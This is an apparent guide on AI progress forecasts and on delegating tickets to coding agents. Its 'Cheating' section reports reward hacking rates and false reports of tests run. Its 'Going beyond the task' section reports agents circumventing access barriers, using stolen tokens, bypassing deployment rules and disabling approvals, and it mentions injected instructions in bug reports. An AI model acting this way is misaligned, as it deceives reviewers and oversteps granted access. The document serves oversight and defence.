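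Another argument from early 2026 was that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow during 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Like Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, it assumed that gains from reinforcement learning would shrink once that stage used a sizeable share of laboratories' compute. Reinforcement learning did come to use a lot of compute, but other sources of progress made up for this, and the slowdown has not come. The prediction for 2027 could still come true.

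Predictions of a plateau were most common after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, but the public considered it a flop. In October, Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Many people in the industry thought agents would have to become a hundred times more reliable or learn on the job before they could do significant jobs. As far as Wiblin can tell, agents became useful without any progress on on-the-job learning or the other supposed obstacles.

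Wiblin's explanation is that agents began to finish long tasks once they made few enough mistakes at each step. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. Someone who tried the first agent and gave up could easily miss that an improvement of one percentage point per step would let it finish most of these tasks.

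Wiblin had made a similar mistake. In a January 2026 video on why experts expected slower progress, he argued that agents were on course to cost more than the people they replaced. He has since retracted much of that argument. An analysis by Redwood Research found that agents' costs on METR's tasks had stayed around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Wiblin had looked at how much longer the models reasoned without allowing enough for the larger tasks they were doing. He cautions that the Redwood finding is one analysis of one benchmark.

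*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter there doubted that any model would reach eight times that length before the end of the year, and none did. The highest 80% horizon METR has published for a model released in 2025 is 66 minutes, for GPT-5.2. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview came close to eight times GPT-5's figure in April, at 3.1 hours, though part of the increase came from METR's change of tasks.

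### Forecasts that were too fast

Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and no model measured above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months after August. He had expected more from larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, which brought steady gains but no big jump.

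In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the end of the year the creator of Claude Code reported that Claude had written all of his changes in the previous month, but most programmers were far below that. Even Anthropic had reached only 80% by the middle of 2026, according to Wiblin. Amodei was roughly right about what the models would soon be able to do but wrong about how quickly people would change the way they work, and he didn't specify whose code he meant.

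*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the most detailed record. In it, AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They also cite a separate survey of forecasters, which supplies the second row below.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
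|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

Across all the measures, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate that rose to 75% when more data came in. But after METR reported on Anthropic in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a different measure, how much AI was speeding up research, was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Even with their most bullish member's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

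### Whether the errors lean one way

In early 2025, forecasters mostly expected too much progress that year, but between GPT-5 and the summer of 2026 they mostly expected too little. They seem to have adjusted to each surprise just before the next one. Greenblatt, for example, allowed for very fast progress in 2025 and then expected too little help from AI in 2026.

Adding speed to every forecast to correct for the recent errors would count the same evidence twice. Cotra was too slow because she gave too much weight to the trend since 2019, and METR's 4.3-month figure already gives more weight to the recent models that surprised her. Several of the slow forecasts also missed the same event, the acceleration that began in late 2025, so they amount to one or two independent mistakes. People also remember failed bold predictions much better than accurate dull ones.

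The record does justify wider ranges. The high end of Cotra's range was 2.7 times the low end, and the outcome is probably near or above the high end. The AI Futures Project's model assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that seems to have happened within three months. A forecast for next spring should therefore give meaningful probability to both a stall and progress much faster than the trend.

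### A weighted forecast for six months ahead

The weights below are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The calculation uses the earlier success formula, a 12-hour starting horizon similar to Opus 4.6's, and a slope of 0.41.

| Case | Weight | Horizon after six months | Chance on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 12 hours | 56% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 35% | 22 hours | 64% |
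| Doubling every 4.3 months | 45% | 32 hours | 69% |
| Twice that pace | 10% | 83 hours | 80% |

The weighted average of these chances is 67%. The 4.3-month case gets the most weight because it fits the recent data best. The seven-month case comes next because reliable work inside OpenAI has improved more slowly than benchmark scores. A complete stall is unlikely within six months because laboratories already have better models than the ones they sell. Customers would see models improve at twice the usual pace only if other laboratories matched the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

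Changing the weights makes little difference.

| Weights, in the same order | Average chance |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 20%, 5% (cautious) | 64% |
| 25% each | 67% |
| 5%, 15%, 50%, 30% (optimistic) | 71% |

The cautious and optimistic forecasters differ by only seven percentage points on the agent's chance of completing a day-long ticket next June, though they would disagree strongly about AI in general.

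The starting point matters more. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error in either direction, which with the original weights would put the average between 56% and 77%. For a team that already uses GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of perhaps 40 hours, the average would be 81%.

The figure can be much lower for real work. Starting from the 35% that OpenAI reported in October for research tasks of four to eight hours, the same weights give 47% in six months. The kind of work matters even more, since the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. No plausible six months of progress would close that gap. Spending an afternoon sorting last month's tickets by type would therefore improve the team's forecast more than spending it choosing better weights.

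### What a breakthrough would change

The historical rate gives about a 7% chance of a breakthrough in the next six months. If a breakthrough doubled the pace of progress, as reasoning models roughly did, and reached customers after three months, the horizon at the end of the six months would be 52 hours instead of 32, assuming it had been doubling every 4.3 months. The chance of success on an eight-hour task would be 75% instead of 69%. Weighted by the 7% chance of a breakthrough, that gain adds less than half a point to the expected success rate, which is small enough to leave out of a six-month plan.

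At the same historical rate, the chance of at least one breakthrough over three years is 36%. If one arrived halfway through, the faster pace would compound for 18 months and make the horizon 18 times as long as it would otherwise have been. Weighted by its probability, a breakthrough adds about 30 times as many doublings to a three-year forecast as to a six-month one.

A three-year forecast is very uncertain even without a breakthrough. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every seven months gives about ten working weeks after three years, while doubling every 4.3 months gives about two working years. Doubling twice as fast as that gives more than a million hours, which is not a meaningful prediction. Laboratories may also struggle to keep increasing their computing power after 2028, so the stall and the seven-month case deserve more weight in a three-year forecast than in a six-month one.

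Agents may not need time horizons of months or years to handle projects that long. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that most large software projects consist of many smaller tasks of a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

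For a long plan, the more useful question may be when agents will be reliable enough to need little checking. By the success formula, an agent would need 6.6 doublings from today's 12 hours to succeed on 95% of eight-hour tasks. That would take 28 months at the 4.3-month rate and nearly four years at the seven-month rate. A breakthrough that doubled the faster pace a year from now would cut the wait from 28 months to about 20. A lead who is signing a three-year contract or planning the size of her team should take the possibility of a breakthrough seriously.

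### What forecasters expect now

Most public forecasts are about automating AI research, which would soon affect every other kind of software work. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The project defines this as an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030.

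The group has often revised its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months and moved the forecast date for full automation of coding more than a year earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecast. The November post applied several methods to much the same evidence, and its dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

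Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it appeared by the end of 2028. In July, before METR's report on Anthropic, Wiblin thought full automation of AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he also saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a much darker forecast from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. It adds that even most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are years away.

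Much of the spread comes from disagreement about work that no program can check. Nobody outside the labs knows how well the skills that models learn from automatically tested tasks carry over to messier work. According to Wiblin, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that imitates a month of work in fields such as product management. Models have clearly improved at such work, but Wiblin knows of no test showing whether the gap with well-defined work is closing, and OpenAI's figures for reliable work suggest that it isn't.

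Forecasters also disagree about how much faster research would go if AI did all of it, because chips and harder problems would still limit progress. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Yet the field's overall pace had stayed roughly constant over that decade. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much came from AI.

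These disagreements affect a team's plans less than they might seem to. A lead who fully believed the AI Futures Project might put half the weight on the fastest case and shrink the others in proportion. Her weighted average for an eight-hour task in six months would rise from 67% to 73%.

### Observations that should change the weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a fairly simple check. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon, the best score should rise by about 4 points in six months at the seven-month rate, 7 at the 4.3-month rate and 14 at twice that pace. If the measured gain typically misses the underlying one by about three points, Bayes' rule turns the original weights into these:

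| Gain in the best score over six months | Stall | 7 months | 4.3 months | Twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6% | 52% | 41% | 0% |
| 7 points | 1% | 33% | 65% | 1% |
| 14 points | 0% | 1% | 22% | 76% |

A gain of 7 points would still leave a one-in-three chance that the true rate was the slower one, so a lead couldn't conclude much from that release alone. A gain of 14 would be strong evidence of a faster pace, unless it came from one unusually large training run. Wiblin made the opposite mistake in July, when he took two Anthropic models released two months apart as a sign that the company's pace had returned to normal. He warned that two data points could not settle the question, and METR's later evidence from unreleased models suggested that the pace had not returned to normal.

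Other observations should also change the forecast:

- If METR or another outside group finds a similar speed-up at a second laboratory, the fastest case deserves much more weight. Anthropic's promised analysis of its own acceleration would be weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to publish.
- If OpenAI's agents start finishing half-hour research tasks 80% of the time by next spring, up from about 16 minutes in October, reliability is catching up with the headline trend. A figure still near 16 minutes would be a reason to start from real-work success rates rather than METR's horizons.
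- If a model meets Epoch AI's standard for employees, which Hong found that none did in November, skills from checkable tasks are probably spreading to messier work.
- If agents' costs climb from around 3% of the human cost towards 30%, laboratories are buying progress with more compute per answer, and they can't do that for long.
- If the leading laboratories agree on a long pause, the stall should get most of the weight at once, whatever the trend lines predict.

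## Decide which tasks to give a coding model

A team lead can't improve the model, but every week she decides which tickets to give an agent. A model is far ahead of a junior engineer in some ways and behind in others, so the tickets she would give a new graduate are only a starting point, and she needs to compare the two one ability at a time.

### How a model compares with a junior engineer

A coding model is much faster than a junior engineer and has much broader knowledge. According to METR, agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the tasks in SRE-Bench at the first attempt. Those tasks involve working out a compiled program's logic without its source code, which few new graduates would know how to begin.

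How much work a task needs can depend on the company's plans. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang (ezyang) imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator and also getting a test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking. That would be absurd for a small script, but if the team planned to release the calculator to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer works out which situation she is in and does what it requires, even if nobody asked, whereas an assistant's first duty is to follow instructions. A very senior new hire starts by reading code, talking to people and doing small starter tasks, but most people would be surprised if a coding agent asked about the company's priorities for the next six months.

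Yang sees three ways to close the gap. Somebody can write down the context for every project, the model can collect it, or the model can learn on the job. Collecting it may mean talking to people, and learning on the job takes time because the model has to launch a feature to gain experience of launching one. Yang therefore doubts that time horizons will stay on trend once tasks need more context than a harness can supply. A junior engineer picks up much of this context by sitting in meetings.

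A junior also remembers corrections. A model carries a correction into later tasks only if the harness saves a note, and notes go out of date. Corrections within a single task now work better. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent halfway through a task as a new goal and dropped earlier constraints, and that Astra keeps track of both.

Models have also become better at asking questions. According to OpenAI, Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, and meanwhile continues with work that doesn't depend on it. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions but holds off on consequential decisions. This saves the agent time but takes up some of the lead's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy when the agent can find an answer itself half the time and the person is free to reply half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should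 search first, which leaves the person answering 50% of the questions. If the agent has other work, it should ask immediately, and the person answers 75%.

People remain accountable for a coding agent's work. If a merged change takes down the checkout page, the engineer who approved it will have to explain it to customers.

That leaves honesty about failure and judgement about scope, where models sometimes fail in ways that a junior rarely would.

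### Cheating

An agent can pass a check without doing the work, for example by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Researchers call this reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models in December, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The table compares these rates with those that Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of ten kinds of work.

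| Model | Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | CheatBench, all work | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 46% | 10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 70% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 75% | 68% |

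Both tests deliberately tempt the model to cheat, so the rates are much higher than a team would see on ordinary tickets. In CheatBench's software tasks, the agent has to fix a problem whose real fix is already in the project's version history, and searching for that fix counts as cheating. On a normal ticket, searching the history is often sensible, so a high score in that column is mostly a warning for teams that test agents on their own old tickets.

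Even a low rate of cheating can add up. Agents get chances to cheat many times a day, according to Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. With 20 real opportunities a day, an agent that takes 0.8% of them would cheat at least once on about 15% of days. At 4.1%, it would do so on about 57% of days.

Hard tickets are riskier to give a coding model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. One CheatBench example shows how this can happen. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment. After seven of its designs were rejected, it searched for a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at it, and opened the file in its next action.

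Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking the model to do its own work could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and one of these reminders made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. The harness can matter as much as the model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in its own harness and 97% in a general-purpose one. Restricting what the agent can access is more dependable. In Thaman's tests, simple restrictions cut cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate.

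Cheating on tests usually shows up in the diff, the list of changed lines. The reviewer should look for edits to test files, values copied from the tests, and branches that handle only the tested inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating. A language model that judged the solution was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. A copied solution may look perfect in the diff, so the reviewer also needs the agent's log to see where it came from.

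Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

An agent may also make false reports, such as saying it ran the tests when it didn't. On coding tasks chosen to provoke this, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about four times as often as Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The reviewer can catch false reports by comparing the agent's summary with its log or by running the tests.

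### Going beyond the task

Agents also do things nobody authorised. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test for this. It gave models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

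The zero is good news, but OpenAI cautions that a test with two planted targets is weak evidence about other work. UK AISI ran a different simulation that didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after only automated replies. When one more sentence in the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often suspected that the simulation wasn't real, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the added sentence clearly helped.

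OpenAI ran a test closer to office work, placing models in situations where they had just met a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A junior engineer who gets the same error will usually ask somebody for access.

OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and had a monitor flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times. Four of Astra's cases show why reading the diff isn't enough.

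| Request | What Astra did | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate duplicate notifications | Took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages | The agent's command log |
| Deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch | Edited the deployment script to get past a rule that only the main branch may go live | The diff, if the reviewer reads the scripts too |
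| Add fake users to a test workspace | Wrote to the database directly after the normal route refused | The command log or the database's access log |
| Set up an hourly helper to fix failing checks | Gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its actions | The helper's settings |

Narrower access would also have prevented most of these actions. For example, an agent that can't read a service's secrets can't use them to finish a task.

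### A rule for delegation

Whether to delegate a ticket depends mainly on the lead's time, because the agent's own time is cheap. Let h be the hours she would need to do the ticket herself, r the hours she needs to specify it and review the result, and c the hours of clean-up after a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a delegated ticket costs her on average:

r + (1 − p) × (h + c)

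She spends r every time, and after a failure she cleans up and then does the work by hand. Delegation saves time if this is less than h, which means:

p > (r + c) / (h + c)

The threshold for a four-hour ticket with half an hour of clean-up is 33% if specifying and reviewing take one hour, and 78% if they take three. Cutting that time from three hours to one lowers the threshold by 44 percentage points, while six months of progress at the 4.3-month doubling rate would raise the agent's success rate on day-long tasks by only about 13 points.

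Whether to give a task to the model also depends on how long the engineer would take to do it herself. Suppose a ticket takes 15 minutes to specify and review, plus 6 minutes to clean up if the model fails. For an engineer who remembers the module and could fix it in 20 minutes, the model must succeed 81% of the time to break even. For a colleague who would need two hours, the break-even rate is 17%, though she would probably take longer to review the result.

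In *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing), the business school professor Ethan Mollick applies the same reasoning to *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals in many fields. Experts took seven hours on average to do a task and an hour to check the model's work, and judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the experts' 72% of the time. An expert who tried the model first and redid the failures would average 1 + 0.28 × 7, or about three hours, per task and save four. Mollick puts the saving at three hours, which would leave an hour for writing the prompt.

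When an agent fails a task, another attempt is worth the review time if the lead finds something fixable in the log, such as a missing instruction. Otherwise the lead should usually take over. In METR's tests, tasks near GPT-5's time horizon split about evenly into ones it always passed, ones it always failed and ones with mixed results. If the agent passes the mixed tasks half the time, its first attempt at a task near its time horizon has a 50% chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the task is one it always fails rises from a third to two-thirds, and a second attempt has only about a 17% chance of success.

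So far the rule assumes that review catches every error. Let e be the share of accepted changes that contain a defect the reviewer missed, over and above the share in the lead's own work, and let L be the hours each such defect costs later. The condition becomes:

p > (r + c) / (h + c − e × L)

Here p is the chance that the reviewer accepts the work. The threshold for p on the four-hour ticket with one hour of review is 33% if accepted changes hide no extra defects. If 10% of them hide one, and each defect takes 10 hours to deal with, the threshold rises to 43%. At 30 hours per defect it reaches 100%, so even an agent that always passes review isn't good enough.

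*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the same kind of limit for an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in errors gives 47 minutes, so using the model saved time only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than that. Doing the whole task without AI took 38 minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a team can do the same division with its own figures.

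Delegation can also lower quality even when it saves time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a formula for how often the final result is right, counting the cases where the engineer catches an error and redoes the work herself. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the engineer 90%, she has to catch about three quarters of its errors to match the quality of her own work.

On a busy team, r should also include the delay to other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a reviewer with a long queue should spend her time on the riskiest drafts and let the safest ones through. To do that, she needs to know which tickets are risky before she reads the drafts.

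### Four tickets

The hours in the table are illustrative, and the success rates come from measurements on similar work. The first rate comes from METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 on a two-hour task. The next two are GPT-6 Astra's rates on FrontierCode 1.1 and on OpenAI's internal database migrations. The last is the rate OpenAI's agents achieved in October on research tasks of four to eight hours. A team that has tested an agent on its tickets should use its own figures instead.

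| Ticket | h | r | c | Threshold | Success rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug with a failing test | 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 74% | 0.9 hours |
| Routine feature | 4 hours | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% | 0.9 hours |
| Database migration | 6 hours | 3 | 1 | 57% | 64% | 0.5 hours |
| Ambiguous design request | 8 hours | 5 | 1 | 67% | 35% | −2.9 hours |

The bug is the easiest task to hand over because the failing test already covers most of the specification. The lead should also describe the correct behaviour in general, so that the agent fixes the cause and not just the tested case. The agent needs a separate branch and a machine where it can run the tests, with read-only test files and no access to production.

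A coding model that reads bug reports from outside also shouldn't have access to any secrets, because attackers can hide instructions in the reports. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan's attacks of this kind succeeded 64.7% of the time against the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% of the time against the best model. In review, the lead should look for special cases written for the test, try an input the test doesn't cover, and check whether nearby code has the same bug.

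The specification for a routine feature has to supply the context that Yang says an assistant lacks. Mollick suggests writing down what the work is for, where the agent's authority ends, what counts as done, and what the agent should check before reporting back. It also helps to name an existing feature to imitate and to state whether the new one needs logging or usage tracking.

OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra on FrontierCode. It told the model to reuse existing utilities, follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated clean-up and add test files only where needed. A team that leaves out such instructions may get worse results than the published score suggests. The agent can install development packages and open a pull request, but a person should merge it. The reviewer should check that the change affects only the intended files and that the new tests fail without the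 change.

Missed errors can easily cancel the estimated half hour saved by delegating the database migration. Suppose 5% of accepted migrations have a defect that takes 20 hours to repair, perhaps because it damaged customer records. The threshold then rises from 57% to 67%, above Astra's 64%, so delegating the whole job loses time.

The lead can change those numbers by asking the agent only to write the migration. She specifies the old and new table layouts, what must stay the same (such as the number of orders and their total value), and how long the tables may stay locked. She also asks for a script that reverses the change. The agent works on a copy of the database and has no production password. The reviewer runs the migration and the reversal on a fresh copy, compares the totals herself, and checks the log for attempts to connect to anything else. Then a person runs the migration on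 the real data, with a backup ready.

An ambiguous design request, such as "make onboarding less confusing", is a bad ticket to delegate in full to a coding model. Most of the work is finding out what the request means, so specifying it takes nearly as long as doing it. A junior engineer would struggle too, but she could ask the product manager and watch a new customer sign up.

Parts of the request still suit an agent. It can interview the lead about what she wants, as one of Mollick's readers suggests, and turn her answers into a first specification. It can also build three rough versions in an afternoon, so she can discard two of them. For this work it needs to read the code and documents and write to a scratch project, but it doesn't need access to the real product or customer data. The lead should ask it to list its assumptions and check them before she looks at the designs, because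 a polished prototype can make a wrong guess about users look like a deliberate decision. Once she has picked a version, the remaining work is often a routine feature, and she can apply the rule again with a much smaller r.

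## Plan review, tools and hiring around changing models

The delegation rule depends on the lead's estimates of how long work takes with and without an agent. Experienced programmers got such estimates badly wrong in the best-known experiment on AI coding tools.

### Felt speed and measured speed

METR ran the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. They had to define the tasks before the coin flip, because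 AI can otherwise look productive just by producing longer code or a larger number of smaller changes. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the percentages work out like this:

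| Time for the same task with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Outside experts' forecast | 37 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

The developers knew their code so well that the AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the projects' size and the models' lack of information about unwritten conventions also contributed, though they call this part of their analysis speculative. They caution that developers on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot.

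METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of which people and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task, plus nine that each take two hours without AI and 4% less with it. If the developer submits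 only the nine, the experiment measures a 4% saving, but across all ten tasks AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the experiment gives very little idea of how much. The earlier 19% slowdown is out of date because it was measured with models that nobody would choose today. Developers' misjudgement of their own speed is a human error, though, and better models may not correct it.

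A lead should therefore record hours instead of asking her engineers whether they feel faster. She could pick 20 tickets that the team has to do anyway, fix their scope, and flip a coin for each to decide whether the engineer uses AI. Engineers should then stick to the assignment. The hours should include the reviewer's time and any rework after the merge. Twenty tickets will reveal only a large difference, but most teams already believe the difference is large.

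### Why more code doesn't bring as much more software

A company cares more about finished software than about one engineer's hours. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The data cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million events such as code changes, tickets and meetings.

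Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare how a firm changed after adoption with how firms that had not yet adopted the tools, or never did, changed over the same months. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm whose managers push for agents early may differ from others in other ways too.

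| Measure | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tickets and projects | Small gain, not significant | Small gain, not significant |

Of the coding gains from assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out a gain in finished work of more than 12%. The tickets didn't seem to get bigger either, since a machine-learning model's estimate of the time an engineer would need for the average ticket stayed about the same.

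Chen and Stratton attribute the lost gains from agents to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The figures are averages across whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, and they end before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. These gains are much larger than those at the 718 firms, probably because these are individual developers who chose the tools. More new apps also appeared in several large app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

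Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly code can replace human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching rise in human effort. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on the two inputs, shows what 0.25 means:

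output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. If code rises by 30% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 11%, close to the ceiling in the firm data. That match is only suggestive, because the equal weights are an assumption. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and a hundred times as much raises it only slightly more. With that much code, 25% more human effort raises output by nearly 25%.

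Companies that build agents have the same problem. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

### Review as the limit on agents

Suppose a team of six has 36 hours a week for review and merges 30 changes a week, each of which takes an hour to review. If agents raise the number of changes by 23%, the increase seen at the 718 firms, the team needs about 37 hours and the review queue grows every week, even if reviews take no longer. If the team instead cuts the average review to 45 minutes, it can handle 48 changes a week. So the lead should start no more agent tasks than the team has time to review.

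Reviewers under this pressure may read less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate*, a June 2026 study of how people review agents' code, reports "rising approval and declining scrutiny". Approval can also rise because agents have improved. To tell the difference, a lead can warn the team that she will occasionally plant a defect in a change on a test branch, then see whether the reviewer catches it.

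Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now serve every stated goal of code review more cheaply than people. He considers mandatory human review of agents' code a dead end because it gives little real assurance and can't keep up with the volume. He is right about the volume, but the changes that METR's maintainers rejected, and the cheating that some models still do, are reasons to keep people reviewing for now. A team can use its own record of rejected changes to tell when human review is no longer needed.

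A team could sensibly move towards Monperrus's position one kind of ticket at a time. At first, a second model could review each change and a person could then check it. If the person finds nothing that the model missed in 60 consecutive changes of one kind, the model probably misses problems in fewer than 5% of such changes. That rate is low enough for people to stop reading every documentation fix, but too high for changes to payments or customer data.

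Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees have built tools that monitor agents and show what they are doing. A smaller company can do this on a modest scale with a page that lists each agent's open changes, the files it touched and the tests it ran.

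### Which tools to build now

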